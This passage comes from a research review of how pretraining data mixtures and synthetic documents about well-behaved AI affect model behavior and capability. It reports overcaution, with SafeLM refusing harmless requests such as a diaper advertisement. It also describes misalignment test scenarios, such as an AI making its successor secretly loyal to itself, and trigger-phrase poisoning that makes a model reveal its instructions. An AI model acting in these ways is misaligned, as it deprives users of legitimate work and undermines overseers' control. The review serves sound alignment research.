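| FastMix, Tan and colleagues | 1 of about 1 million parameters | 1.3 GPU-hours, against 720.5 for RegMix | Average benchmark score of 48.2, against 47.2 for RegMix |

### An example with three sources

Suppose a developer has web text, code and essays on ethics, and trains five proxy models. The numbers are invented and leave out the noise of real runs. The capability score comes from a test of coding and mathematics, and the behavior score is the percentage of test scenarios in which the model acts honestly.

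| Web | Code | Ethics | Capability score | Behavior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 38 | 50 |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 | 50 |
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 38 | 50 |
| 55% | 40% | 5% | 39 | 65 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 38 | 70 |

With c for the share of code and e for the share of ethics, a simple regression fits these runs exactly:

capability = 40 − 50(c − 0.4)² − 20e

behavior = 50 + 400e − 2000e²

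If the target is capability alone, the best mixture is 60 percent web text, 40 percent code and no ethics text. A search that averages the 100 best candidate mixtures, as RegMix does, would return a small share of ethics text, because some of the near-best mixtures contain a little.

Now let behavior enter the target with weight λ:

target = (1 − λ) × capability + λ × behavior

Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives the best share of ethics:

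e = (400λ − 20(1 − λ)) / 4000λ

| Weight on behavior | Best share of ethics | Capability score | Behavior score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 39.9 | 52.0 |
| 0.10 | 5.5% | 38.9 | 66.0 |
| 0.20 | 8.0% | 38.4 | 69.2 |

The share of ethics text stays at zero until the weight λ passes 1/21 (about 0.048), then rises steeply. Doubling λ from 0.05 to 0.10 multiplies the share by eleven. A developer who picks λ without much thought may get almost no ethics text or a great deal of it.

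The developer can avoid this by setting a minimum behavior score. With a minimum of 60, the mixture with the highest capability is 2.9 percent ethics and has a capability score of 39.4.

The result also depends on how useful the essays are for coding and mathematics. If they were nearly as useful as the web text they displace, so that the coefficient on e was −2 instead of −20, a weight of about 0.005 on behavior would be enough to include them in the mixture. If the coefficient were positive, they would be included even if nobody measured behavior.

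### What happens to normative text already on the web

Wettig and colleagues ran a RegMix-style search over the 24 topics of their web corpus. Training 512 models of 50 million parameters each took about 360 GPU-hours in total, roughly twice as many as training one of their later 1-billion-parameter models. They optimized for two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, including law and moral scenarios. HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose the most likely continuation of a short description.

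They also examined two quality filters, which score each document and keep the highest-scoring ones. FineWeb-Edu uses a small classifier that predicts a large model's ratings of educational value. DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table shows the percentage of tokens from each of the five topics where normative text is most common, and from science for comparison.

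| Topic | Whole corpus | Best for MMLU | Best for HellaSwag | Best for both | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.9 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Literature, including philosophy | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Crime and law | 3.1 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
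| Total of these five | 25.5 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 22.5 | 26.0 | 33.5 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 | 15.8 | 8.4 |

Optimizing for benchmarks reduced the combined share of the five topics by an eighth to a fifth, a modest loss considering that science grew more than sixfold in two of the three mixtures. Individual topics changed much more. Under MMLU, law nearly doubled, probably because the exams include questions about it, while social life almost disappeared. Under HellaSwag, law shrank and social life grew. Only literature fell sharply under every target, to about a third of its original share or less.

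After quality filtering, this text made up at least as large a share of the corpus as before. Each run used about 30 billion of the corpus's 200 billion tokens, so a topic unaffected by the filter would keep 15 percent of its text. Based on the shares in the table, FineWeb-Edu kept about 25 percent of the text on religion, 18 percent of literature, 16 percent of politics, 11 percent of crime and law, and 4 percent of social life. Filtering for educational value therefore increased the share of text about religion and sharply reduced the share about family and friends.

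The form of the writing also changes. The mixture optimized for both benchmarks cut stories, poems and other creative writing from 1.9 to 0.3 percent of tokens, and essays and other long nonfiction from 6.6 to 4.5 percent. By contrast, FineWeb-Edu roughly doubled the share of long nonfiction to 13.7 percent, and DCLM-fasttext nearly tripled the share of creative writing to 5.4 percent.

Wettig and colleagues do not report a separate weight for ethics or philosophy, or whether the religious pages that passed the educational filter were sermons or histories of the Reformation. The filter would plausibly keep more of the histories, in which case the share of religious text could rise while the amount of moral exhortation fell.

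It is also hard to tell whether the changes affected how models understand people. The topic mixture for both benchmarks raised average accuracy over nine tests from 51.6 to 53.7 percent but lowered accuracy on Social IQa (the same test of social situations) from 49.9 to 47.8 percent. A shortage of text about social life probably wasn't the cause, since this mixture contained slightly more of it than before, and the HellaSwag mixture contained even more but scored 47.6 percent on Social IQa.

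Xie and colleagues' search over the Pile gives more specific evidence because its sources are narrower. Philosophy papers rose from 0.27 to 2.74 percent of tokens, while court opinions fell from 3.86 to 0.43 percent and the largest collection of books from 6.76 to 2.24. But technical text fell at least as much, with scientific preprints going from 10.52 to 0.36 percent and code from 4.27 to 1.79. Ordinary web pages grew from 11 to 61 percent.

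The final model had lower loss than the baseline on all 22 sources, including those with reduced shares, such as court opinions. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text and gains little from more examples of very unpredictable text, while training on the text in between improves its predictions on all three kinds.

Mao and Du found a similar pattern in the RegMix runs. Philosophy papers had one of the most favorable separate contributions of the 17 sources. Court opinions had an unfavorable one but combined well with web pages (an interaction of −2.31). In a mixture of 60 percent web pages and 4 percent court opinions, that interaction lowers the loss by 2.31 × 0.6 × 0.04, or about 0.055, compared with the separate contributions alone. These runs measured loss on web pages, though, so the results show that philosophy and law help a model predict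 web text. A search that minimized loss on code might weight both sources quite differently.

### Whether optimization squeezes out value-laden text

As developers rely more on automated search to choose training data, the search could remove value-laden text simply because it does not raise the score. This would happen only if the score does not measure behavior and the text does little for the skills it does measure.

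Published mixture searches do not measure behavior. Li and colleagues ranked mixtures by nine benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, code and mathematics. Liu and colleagues used the loss on web pages, as did Tan and colleagues. MMLU contains questions about morality, but a model can answer them correctly without acting well. A developer may leave behavior out because post-training is meant to set it later, but this is a good reason only if post-training can do so whatever the pretraining data contained.

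The other condition mostly fails for web text, which kept a substantial share under every target. It is more likely to hold for documents written to teach good conduct, but none of these searches included such documents, so their weight is unmeasured.

A mixture search can only remove what the developer lists separately. If essays on honesty are part of a source called "web," their share rises and falls with the rest of that source. The comments that Minder and colleagues inserted into web pages have no share of their own. Document-level quality filters are more of a threat to such text because they can reject one page and keep another from the same source.

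Most search methods also include terms that keep a source's share from falling to zero, though these terms vary greatly in strength. At every step, Xie and colleagues set the mixture to 99.9 percent optimized weights and 0.1 percent equal weights. With 22 sources, this guarantees each one at least 0.0045 percent of the tokens, or only about 23 million in a run of 500 billion.

Tan and colleagues added a penalty for uneven mixtures, λ Σ kᵢ ln kᵢ, with λ at about 0.00001. If the loss were linear in the shares, each source's best share would be proportional to e^(−gᵢ/λ), where gᵢ is the loss per unit of share. A source that was worse than another by 0.0001 nats per unit of share would then get e^(−10), or about 1/22,000, of the other's share. The penalty is far too weak to keep a source in the mixture if it does not help the score. Tan and colleagues report that such terms do little on industrial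 data and recommend a strict cap on repetition, for instance three times a source's original size.

Caps on growth protect small sources indirectly by limiting the share that favored sources can take. Wettig and colleagues allowed no topic to grow more than 6.5-fold. Science reached 6.4 times its original share in the MMLU mixture, so without the cap it might well have displaced more of everything else. They also penalized departures from the original corpus, and the penalty grows without limit as a topic's share approaches zero. Social life still fell to 0.1 percent. This kind of penalty doesn't protect newly written documents, because their share of the original corpus is zero.

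Some fixed rules give small sources a much larger share. In temperature sampling, the developer raises each source's natural share to the power 1/T and rescales. Chen and colleagues list eight multilingual models trained this way, with T between 1.43 and 3.33. In a corpus of 89.9 percent web text, 10 percent code and 0.1 percent ethics, the share of ethics would rise to 0.7 percent at T = 1.43 and to 7.9 percent at T = 3.33. Developers used the method to keep English from crowding out scarce languages, which shows that they will set aside part of a budget for something they want the model to have. UniMax, another rule in the survey, gives all sources equal shares but limits how often each may repeat. With a limit of four passes, a collection of 50 million tokens would supply 200 million, or 0.04 percent of a 500-billion-token run.

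The most direct remedy is to include behavior in the target, which researchers have tried in post-training. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) compares ways of combining a dataset that rewards helpful answers with one that rewards harmless answers. The starting model scored 51.6 percent on Toxigen, a toxic-language test where higher is better. Training on the helpfulness data alone made harmlessness worse, lowering that score to 36.1. Training on the harmlessness data alone raised it to 100 but lowered the score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, from 8.6 to 6.7. With equal weight on the two datasets, the model scored 99.9 on Toxigen and 15.5 on AlpacaEval. Another weighting reached the same Toxigen score but only 6.9 on AlpacaEval, so the choice of weights determined whether the gain in harmlessness came with a loss in helpfulness.

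In *MOSAIC*, Dou and Yang (2026) searched for fine-tuning mixtures that, under a fixed budget, would make a model safe over several turns of conversation, unlikely to refuse innocent requests, and able to follow precise instructions. They chose what data to add next by looking at where the model failed. Their best mixture also did better than a random one on separate tests of resistance to attacks, needless refusals and capability. Both studies concern fine-tuning, where a full run takes little compute and the model can already hold a conversation. Their methods could in principle carry over to pretraining, but a base model's behavior is harder to score.

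### Whether small models predict large ones

All of this matters less if the searches are unreliable. Liu and colleagues found a high correlation of 0.97, but their largest models had 1 billion parameters and their target was loss on web text. Li and colleagues used benchmark scores to check proxies against 96 models trained on 50 billion tokens each. Proxies trained on 2 billion tokens ranked the mixtures fairly well for mathematics (a correlation of 0.85), less well for code (0.60), and very poorly for general benchmarks (0.12). When they ran RegMix with 112 such proxies, the resulting mixture had an average rank of 38.0 among the 96 models. Giving every source an equal share did slightly better without any search, with an average rank of 36.7.

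Other comparisons are similarly discouraging. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, reran several methods on a model of about 300 million parameters. Equal shares averaged 35.4 percent over nine benchmarks, data mixing laws 35.4, RegMix 35.7 and DoReMi 36.5. These small differences are weak evidence, because the researchers were promoting their own method, which scored 37.9, and models of this size score close to chance on several of the tests. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, attribute the inconsistent results of earlier methods to badly estimated constants in the formulas that link shares to loss. Tan and colleagues, drawing on industrial experience, advise caution with proxy models under 0.5 billion parameters, which they found gave noisy mixtures and were biased toward certain sources.

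Proxy searches are unreliable, so a low weight for normative text is weak evidence that the text would harm a large model. Wettig and colleagues found that the original RegMix procedure returned different mixtures with different random seeds. Xie and colleagues got a different main source when they used a larger proxy, and suggest that there may be several good mixtures. Small shifts near the best mixture lower performance very little, so a developer could choose the mixture with the most normative text from several that score about equally.

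On the other hand, the same weakness makes behavior hard to include. A model of 1 million parameters can't follow a scenario about fraud, let alone choose an honest action in it, so the searches that use the least compute can't measure behavior. Measuring it is more realistic with the averaged models of Li and colleagues, which have 1.7 billion parameters. If behavior isn't measured, the developer has to set the share of normative content by hand and let the search divide up the rest.

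## Experiments that add documents about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues set the share by hand, at about 1 percent, and measured both behavior and capability. They were testing an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. A language model learns from its training text how different kinds of characters tend to behave, and much of the text about AI systems, from science fiction to safety research, describes them deceiving or overpowering people. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave like those AI systems. If so, adding documents about well-behaved AI systems should improve its behavior.

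The models had 6.9 billion parameters. The 500 billion tokens of pretraining text came from DCLM, a filtered web corpus. The 50 billion tokens of midtraining text included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to prepare the models for the format of the tests. Four main models differed in their text about AI:

- The baseline used the corpus as it was.
- The filtered model used a corpus without the documents flagged by a list of AI-related terms.
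- The good-conduct model used the full corpus and 5.5 billion tokens of the synthetic documents about well-behaved AI.
- The bad-conduct model used the full corpus and a similar quantity of documents in which the AI system acts badly.

Other models got the documents late in training. Some got 500 million tokens of them during midtraining only, and others got the same 500 million tokens, plus replay data, in a short extra stage after midtraining.

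### Effects on behavior

To measure behavior, Tice and colleagues had a language model write 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor share the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the AI system's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting each question.

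Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety. The synthetic documents were written to match these questions, with an average of about 2,800 good-conduct documents per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Model | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
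|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Good conduct, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Good conduct, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
| Good conduct, extra stage | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| Bad conduct, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Bad conduct, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% | 37.9% |
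| Bad conduct, extra stage | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 39.0% |

Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the baseline only weakly preferred the good action before post-training. Adding the good-conduct documents made this preference strong, and the effect was just as large on the held-out questions.

Adding the documents late used fewer tokens. The extra stage used an eleventh of the documents that the good-conduct model saw throughout training, but it lowered the base model's rate further and did nearly as well after post-training. The same 500 million tokens lost much more of their effect in post-training when they were spread through midtraining. Telling the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless narrowed the gap. The rates on the matched questions were then 9.3 percent with documents throughout training, 13.8 percent with documents only in midtraining and 9.4 percent with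 the extra stage, compared with 33.5 percent for the baseline.

Filtering had a smaller effect, leaving the model only about four points better than the baseline after post-training. Combining the two methods lowered the base model's rate to 4.2 percent on matched questions. After post-training, that model's rate was 15.6 percent, slightly worse than that of the good-conduct model trained on the full corpus.

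After post-training, the model that saw bad-conduct documents throughout was better behaved than the baseline, which is hard to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target, but the models that saw such documents only late stayed worse than the baseline.

### How much the behavioral result shows

The documents closely resembled the questions. When Tice and colleagues posted an early version of the work online, one commenter guessed that much of the effect came from this resemblance. The held-out questions partly address this objection because no documents matched them, but the same language model wrote both sets of questions from similar material about AI risk.

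The experiments with fiction support the commenter. Tice and colleagues tried about 880 million tokens of their rewritten public-domain fiction, and another 350 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character identified only by a special token. Each collection made up 1 to 2 percent of midtraining and did much worse than the documents written around the test scenarios. In reply to the commenter, Tice and colleagues estimated that the stories about the virtuous character contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave. This explanation and the commenter's could both be true, and the experiment cannot separate them.

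Better post-training might also achieve much of the gain. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of about the same size, was trained without these documents and had a misalignment rate of 15.2 percent on the matched questions, the same as the model with the extra stage. Tice and colleagues borrowed most of its post-training recipe but left out reinforcement learning. Their post-training data mainly covered misuse and toxic language, not the deception and pursuit of power that the questions tested. A developer whose safety training targeted deception and the pursuit of power would have less to gain from the documents, at least on this test. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, chose the bad action less than 1 percent of the time, so the test could not show further improvement in it.

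The improvement lasted through some kinds of further training but not others. The models' misalignment rates stayed roughly the same after another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, all four main models started giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the good-conduct model was not consistently more resistant. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also found that a little conflicting data later in training can override what such documents teach. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines the same hypothesis.

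### Effects on capability

Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained models on seven capability benchmarks, all scored as percentages. MMLU consists of exam questions, GSM8K of math word problems, and ARC Easy of school science questions. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two methods would work for an everyday physical task. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, PopQA tests recall of facts, and CUTE tests spelling and the handling of individual characters.

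| Model | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49 |
| Filtered | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 61 | 10 | 28 | 48 |
| Good conduct, throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 45 |
| Good conduct, midtraining only | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 11 | 32 | 47 |
| Good conduct, extra stage | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 32 | 47 |

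The losses varied by test. When the documents were included throughout training, scores on ARC Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points, together accounting for more than two thirds of the drop in the average. Random guessing scores 50 on PIQA, so the model lost about two thirds of the baseline's lead over guessing. When the documents were inserted late, the ARC Easy score stayed about the same and GSM8K rose slightly, but MMLU fell by 6 points.

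Tice and colleagues describe the safety tax as "minimal" and say the average drops by 2 to 4 points. This is fair for the rounded averages, but the individual scores give a drop of 4.6 points for the model trained with the documents throughout. They acknowledge that results vary between tests and that reasoning sometimes suffers. Their statement that MMLU scores "remain largely consistent" is accurate for that model but not for the two late-insertion models. A developer whose customers compare scores on particular tests would be unlikely to consider a loss of 11 points minimal.

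The 11-point drop in reasoning with 1 percent value-laden text is far too large for displacement of other text to explain, and results from the other models in the study suggest that much of it is peculiar to individual runs. It would therefore also be wrong to attribute the whole drop to the value-laden text.

### Why displacement cannot explain the drop

Tice and colleagues leave it unclear whether the documents used throughout training were added to the web text or replaced some of it. At 4,194,304 tokens a batch, the pretraining length in their settings is about 119,200 steps. Another 5 billion tokens would add about 1,200 steps, but the settings list no longer run. The download page for one of the models, Geodesic Research's *sfm_unfiltered_cpt_alignment_upsampled_base*, describes the training setup as identical for all models except for the content about AI. That would fit replacement,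 but the same page also lists the documents as an addition to the full 500 billion tokens of web text.

The extra stage added about 240 steps to the finished baseline without replacing any of its training data, so displacement cannot explain that model's loss of about 2 points.

For the model with documents throughout, the answer makes little difference. Under the Chinchilla formula, displacing 1 percent of a 500-billion-token run raises the loss by about 0.0006 nats. The effect on test scores can be estimated from how much they improve with more text, which *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo 2 family. The model averaged 43.0 percent on 16 tests after 210 billion tokens, and the version trained on 4 trillion averaged 45.8, a gain of 2.8 points from nineteen times as much text.

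If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, removing 1 percent of the text costs

2.8 × ln(1/0.99) / ln(19) ≈ 0.01 points

A larger model makes better use of extra text, and the tests were different, so the true figure for the 6.9-billion-parameter model could easily be several times higher than the estimate. But even twenty times the estimate would be 0.2 points, and the observed drop was 4.6 points. Almost all of the drop must therefore be due to interference or chance, whether or not the documents replaced web text.

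### Interference or chance

The six other models with synthetic documents help distinguish between these. The table shows how far each model's average on the seven tests moved from that of the baseline trained on the same corpus. The changes are calculated from rounded scores, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful.

| Documents and corpus | Throughout | Midtraining only | Extra stage |
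|---|---|---|---|
| Good conduct, full corpus | −4.6 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Good conduct, filtered corpus | −1.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Bad conduct, full corpus | −3.3 | −1.4 | −0.4 |

Eight of the nine changes are negative, and the average change is −1.6 points. The losses are largest for the models trained on the most documents. This looks like a small real loss in capability, but the nine comparisons are not independent because six use the same baseline model. If that model scored high by chance, all six would look like losses.

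With the filtered corpus, adding the same good-conduct documents barely lowered the average score. PIQA, which had fallen sharply with the other corpus, stayed at 66 when the documents were included throughout training and rose to 69 when they were included only in midtraining. But GSM8K fell from 35 to 24 when they were included throughout. If the documents reliably damaged a particular skill, scores should have fallen on the same tests with both corpora.

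With the full corpus, PIQA scores for the three insertion times were 54, 58 and 63 with bad-conduct documents and 55, 58 and 63 with good-conduct documents, so the moral content of the documents did not cause the drop in PIQA. MMLU fell to 47 in both models given good-conduct documents late, but stayed at 52 or 53 in those given bad-conduct documents late. On the filtered corpus, late good-conduct documents lowered MMLU by only a point.

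Tice and colleagues offer three explanations for the losses. One is ordinary variation between runs, since they trained only one model of each kind. PIQA's usual test set has about 1,800 questions, which gives a standard error of about one point, so chance in the selection of questions cannot explain an 11-point drop. But two models trained by the same recipe can also differ because of their random starting parameters, and Tice and colleagues did not measure this variation. They do cite research that found training to be surprisingly stable across random seeds, which suggests that chance does not explain the whole drop.

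The second explanation is that the models with documents throughout saw their training data in a different order. They were also newly pretrained, while the baseline came from an earlier project. The comparison between filtered models is somewhat cleaner because both sides come from new runs, and it showed a drop of 1.1 points. But data order in pretraining cannot explain the losses with late insertion, because those models started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the baseline.

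The third possible explanation is that DCLM was tuned on four of the seven tests, and almost any change to the corpus might undo the benefit. The results fit this explanation, since with documents throughout, the average score fell by 7.3 points on the four tuned tests and by 1.0 on the other three. But PopQA had little room to fall from 11 percent, and IFEval depends heavily on post-training, so scores on those two tests might not have fallen much anyway. The filtered model is also evidence against this explanation, because its average on the four tuned tests fell by less than a point even though 9.3 percent of its pretraining text was replaced.

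A fourth possibility is that the models answered differently without knowing less. The baseline scored 66 on PIQA, while Bordt and Pawelczyk's much smaller OLMo model scored 73 after less than half as much training. The two teams may have presented the questions differently, but the smaller model's higher score suggests that something other than knowledge lowered the larger models' scores, such as how they handled the question format after post-training. Measuring the models' loss on ordinary text would be a better test of whether they had learned less.

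These experiments are compatible with interference lowering the scores of models this size by anywhere from 0 to about 3 points. The evidence for a drop of 4 or 5 points is poor because it comes from a single run. OLMo 3 7B averaged 66 percent on the same tests, 17 points above the baseline, so the rest of the training recipe mattered far more than the documents did.

### Ten small changes in one run

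Bordt and Pawelczyk ran a better-controlled test of whether small changes to the training text disturb a model. To save money, they carried out ten unrelated pretraining experiments, none of them about values, in a single run. This would work only if the experiments did not affect the rest of the model.

They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and replaced 3.7 billion of these, or 1.8 percent, with experimental material. It included:

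- 180 million tokens of synthetic mathematics problems
- 26 million tokens about invented people and things
- 235 million tokens of "poisoned" text, which taught the model to misbehave whenever it met a trigger phrase
- 210 million tokens with random noise added to their internal representations

The comparison model had the same starting parameters and saw the same text in the same order, apart from the replacements. This removes two of the sources of chance variation that affect the results of Tice and colleagues. The experiment also definitely replaced text rather than adding to it.

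| Measure | Without the experiments | With the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on new text | 2.6088 nats | 2.6100 nats |
| Accuracy on 10,000 test questions | 55.51% | 55.15% |

Accuracy fell by 0.36 points, less than the standard error of either score. The loss rose by 0.0012 nats. This is close to the scaling formula's prediction, under the 2022 constants, of about 0.0014 nats for replacing 1.8 percent of a 210-billion-token run with useless text. That prediction is an upper estimate, because 2.6 billion of the replacement tokens came from the same pool as the text they replaced and should have been worth about as much. If only the other 1.15 billion tokens were useless, the formula predicts 0.0004 nats, and the remaining 0.0008 would be interference or chance. Either way the effect is tiny, even though some of the material was much stranger than an essay about an honest AI.

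The small additions still had their intended effects. After training on the mathematics problems, which made up 0.09 percent of the tokens, the model solved far more problems of that kind, including a few that needed more steps than any it had trained on. It correctly answered a quarter of the questions about the invented facts. The poisoned text made it reveal its instructions much more often when the trigger phrase appeared.

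Bordt and Pawelczyk also checked whether the experiments interfered with each other. They took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on text containing about 1 percent of one experiment's material, and measured the outcomes of all the other experiments. They found no significant effects. The same method did detect connections where one would expect them. Training on the answers to ARC Easy raised scores on its harder companion test by 6.2 points.

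These results make it unlikely that any 1 percent of unusual text will disrupt a training run. They are less informative about documents concentrated at the end of training, where Tice and colleagues made half of the last billion tokens synthetic. The experiments behind these results also had narrow aims, whereas documents about AI conduct are meant to change the model's behavior in many situations, which gives them more opportunity to affect other skills.

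There is some evidence from a larger model. O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, reports that the group later trained Nemotron 3, a 120-billion-parameter model, on synthetic documents. According to O'Brien, the model acted on what the documents taught and matched the capabilities of a version trained without them. A forthcoming paper uses the same method.

### What the documents cost to produce

Tice and colleagues paid about $500 per billion synthetic tokens, using two inexpensive commercial models at bulk rates. At that price, all 11 billion tokens would cost $5,500, though the actual total may have been different because they also used several open models. The 5.5 billion tokens for the good-conduct model would cost $2,750, or about 8 percent of the $35,000 cost of a complete run.

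Inserting the documents late costs much less. The 500 million tokens of documents would cost $250. At the average rate for the whole run, training on the extra billion tokens would take about 36 GPU hours and cost roughly $63. A developer can also add the extra stage to a model it already has, and try several sets of documents without repeating pretraining.

The price per token does not depend on the size of the model that trains on the documents. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, a 1 percent share would be 150 billion tokens and would cost $75,000 at the same rate. Better documents would cost more, since a developer might want a stronger model to write them and people to check them. But the developer might also need far fewer documents. The base models' misalignment rates reached roughly their final level early in midtraining, so Tice and colleagues suggest that a smaller quantity would have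 done as well.

The effect on capabilities also depends on when a developer trains on the documents. In their discussion with the commenter, Tice and colleagues called the last steps of training "fairly expensive real estate," because developers want to reserve them for capabilities that further training tends to erode. This gives developers a reason to add the documents earlier, even though it then takes more tokens to have the same effect on the base model.

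## Experiments that rewrite or annotate text already in the corpus

A developer can also add moral content to pages the model would have trained on anyway. They can rewrite a harmful page so that it explains the harm, or keep the original text and insert a label or short comment.

Either way, most of the tokens still carry the facts and language of the original page. In the notation used for scaling laws, r is the number of ordinary tokens that one normative token is worth. A rewritten page that keeps nearly all its information has an r close to 1, so a developer could rewrite many pages and lose the equivalent of very few ordinary tokens. An inserted comment may have an r close to zero, but it is short. If one page in ten gets a 50-token comment and the average page has 1,000 tokens, the comments make up about 0.5 percent of the text. Under the 2022 constants, displacing that much ordinary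 text in a 500-billion-token run raises the loss by about 0.0003 nats, even if the model learns nothing general from the comments.

Interference is harder to predict. Rewriting can lose facts, and comments interrupt ordinary prose with text that no web page would contain.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced preference-tagged pretraining. An automatic scorer estimates how people would judge each passage, and a marker in front of the passage labels it good or bad. The model trains on both kinds. To get only good text from the trained model, a developer includes the "good" marker in the prompt. In models of about 100 million parameters, this method produced less toxic text than fine-tuning on the same preferences.

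### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined several changes of this kind to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers rated each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful), and the higher rating determined the treatment:

- Pages rated 0 stayed as they were.
- A language model with 8 billion parameters rewrote pages rated 1 to 3, for example as classroom lectures or podcasts that explain why the subject is sensitive.
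- Pages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request. The researchers then had a language model turn these dialogues into moral lessons in the style of educational web pages.
- Harmful text left in its original form got a special warning marker at 5 percent of its token positions, chosen at random.

The marker also allows filtered decoding, a safeguard applied while the model writes an answer. The software keeps several candidate continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning marker.

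Directly after safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so they looked equally safe. Maini and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each one on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The problems are harmless, but training on them tends to erode refusals. The table shows each model's attack success rate afterwards, the share of harmful requests it complied with. From the third row on, each model adds one ingredient to those in the row above.

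| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safe pages only | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers and filtered decoding | about 8% |

Training on safe pages alone made the model easier to exploit than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The later steps all helped, but they came in a fixed order, so the experiment does not show what moral lessons would achieve without the refusal dialogues. The last row also combines a change in training with a change in decoding. Keeping several candidates increases the computation needed for every answer, and capability tests don't measure that increase.

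Maini and colleagues tested four of these models on nine benchmarks. ARC-Challenge is a harder version of ARC Easy, and OpenBookQA also covers elementary science. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, TriviaQA tests factual recall, and Winogrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

| Test | Raw web text | Safe pages only | Plus rewritten pages | Plus refusals and moral lessons |
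|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 45.1 | 46.4 | 46.9 | 45.8 |
| ARC Easy | 76.0 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 18.8 | 20.2 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| GSM8K | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 4.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 41.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| PIQA | 77.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| TriviaQA | 35.2 | 34.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Winogrande | 57.5 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
| MMLU | 27.4 | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Average | 42.8 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |

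The averages differ by less than a point, and the full mixture scores slightly higher than raw text. Three of the tests provide little information at this scale. The models were close to guessing on CommonsenseQA (five options per question) and MMLU (four options), and they solved very few GSM8K problems. On the other six tests, the four averages lie between 55.3 and 55.7.

These results rule out a large interference cost, but they barely constrain r. Maini and colleagues released 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, which would fill a sixth of a 600-billion-token run if each token were used once. Under the 2022 constants, filling that sixth with worthless text would raise the loss by about 0.011 nats. The rough conversion from tokens to test scores used for Tice and colleagues' models gives a drop of about 0.2 points. The benchmarks could not reliably detect a drop that small, so they cannot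 show whether a model learns as much from a rewritten page as from the original.

The recipe may have made the model less useful instead. Maini and colleagues tested 300 harmless requests that only sound harmful and found no increase in refusals. Two later teams got less favorable results. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found SafeLM helpful on 88.7 percent of a sample of everyday instructions, compared with 93.7 percent for a same-size model with standard pretraining. SafeLM scored 13.1 percent on IFEval, and the standard model scored 27.4 percent. In one case, SafeLM refused to write a diaper advertisement because the product was for children.

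Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2 percent of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, about twice the rate of their own models. When they replaced its post-training data with their own, the rate fell to 17.3 percent, but more attacks succeeded. Much of the excess refusal, and some of the resistance to attack, therefore came from SafeLM's post-training rather than from the rewritten pages.

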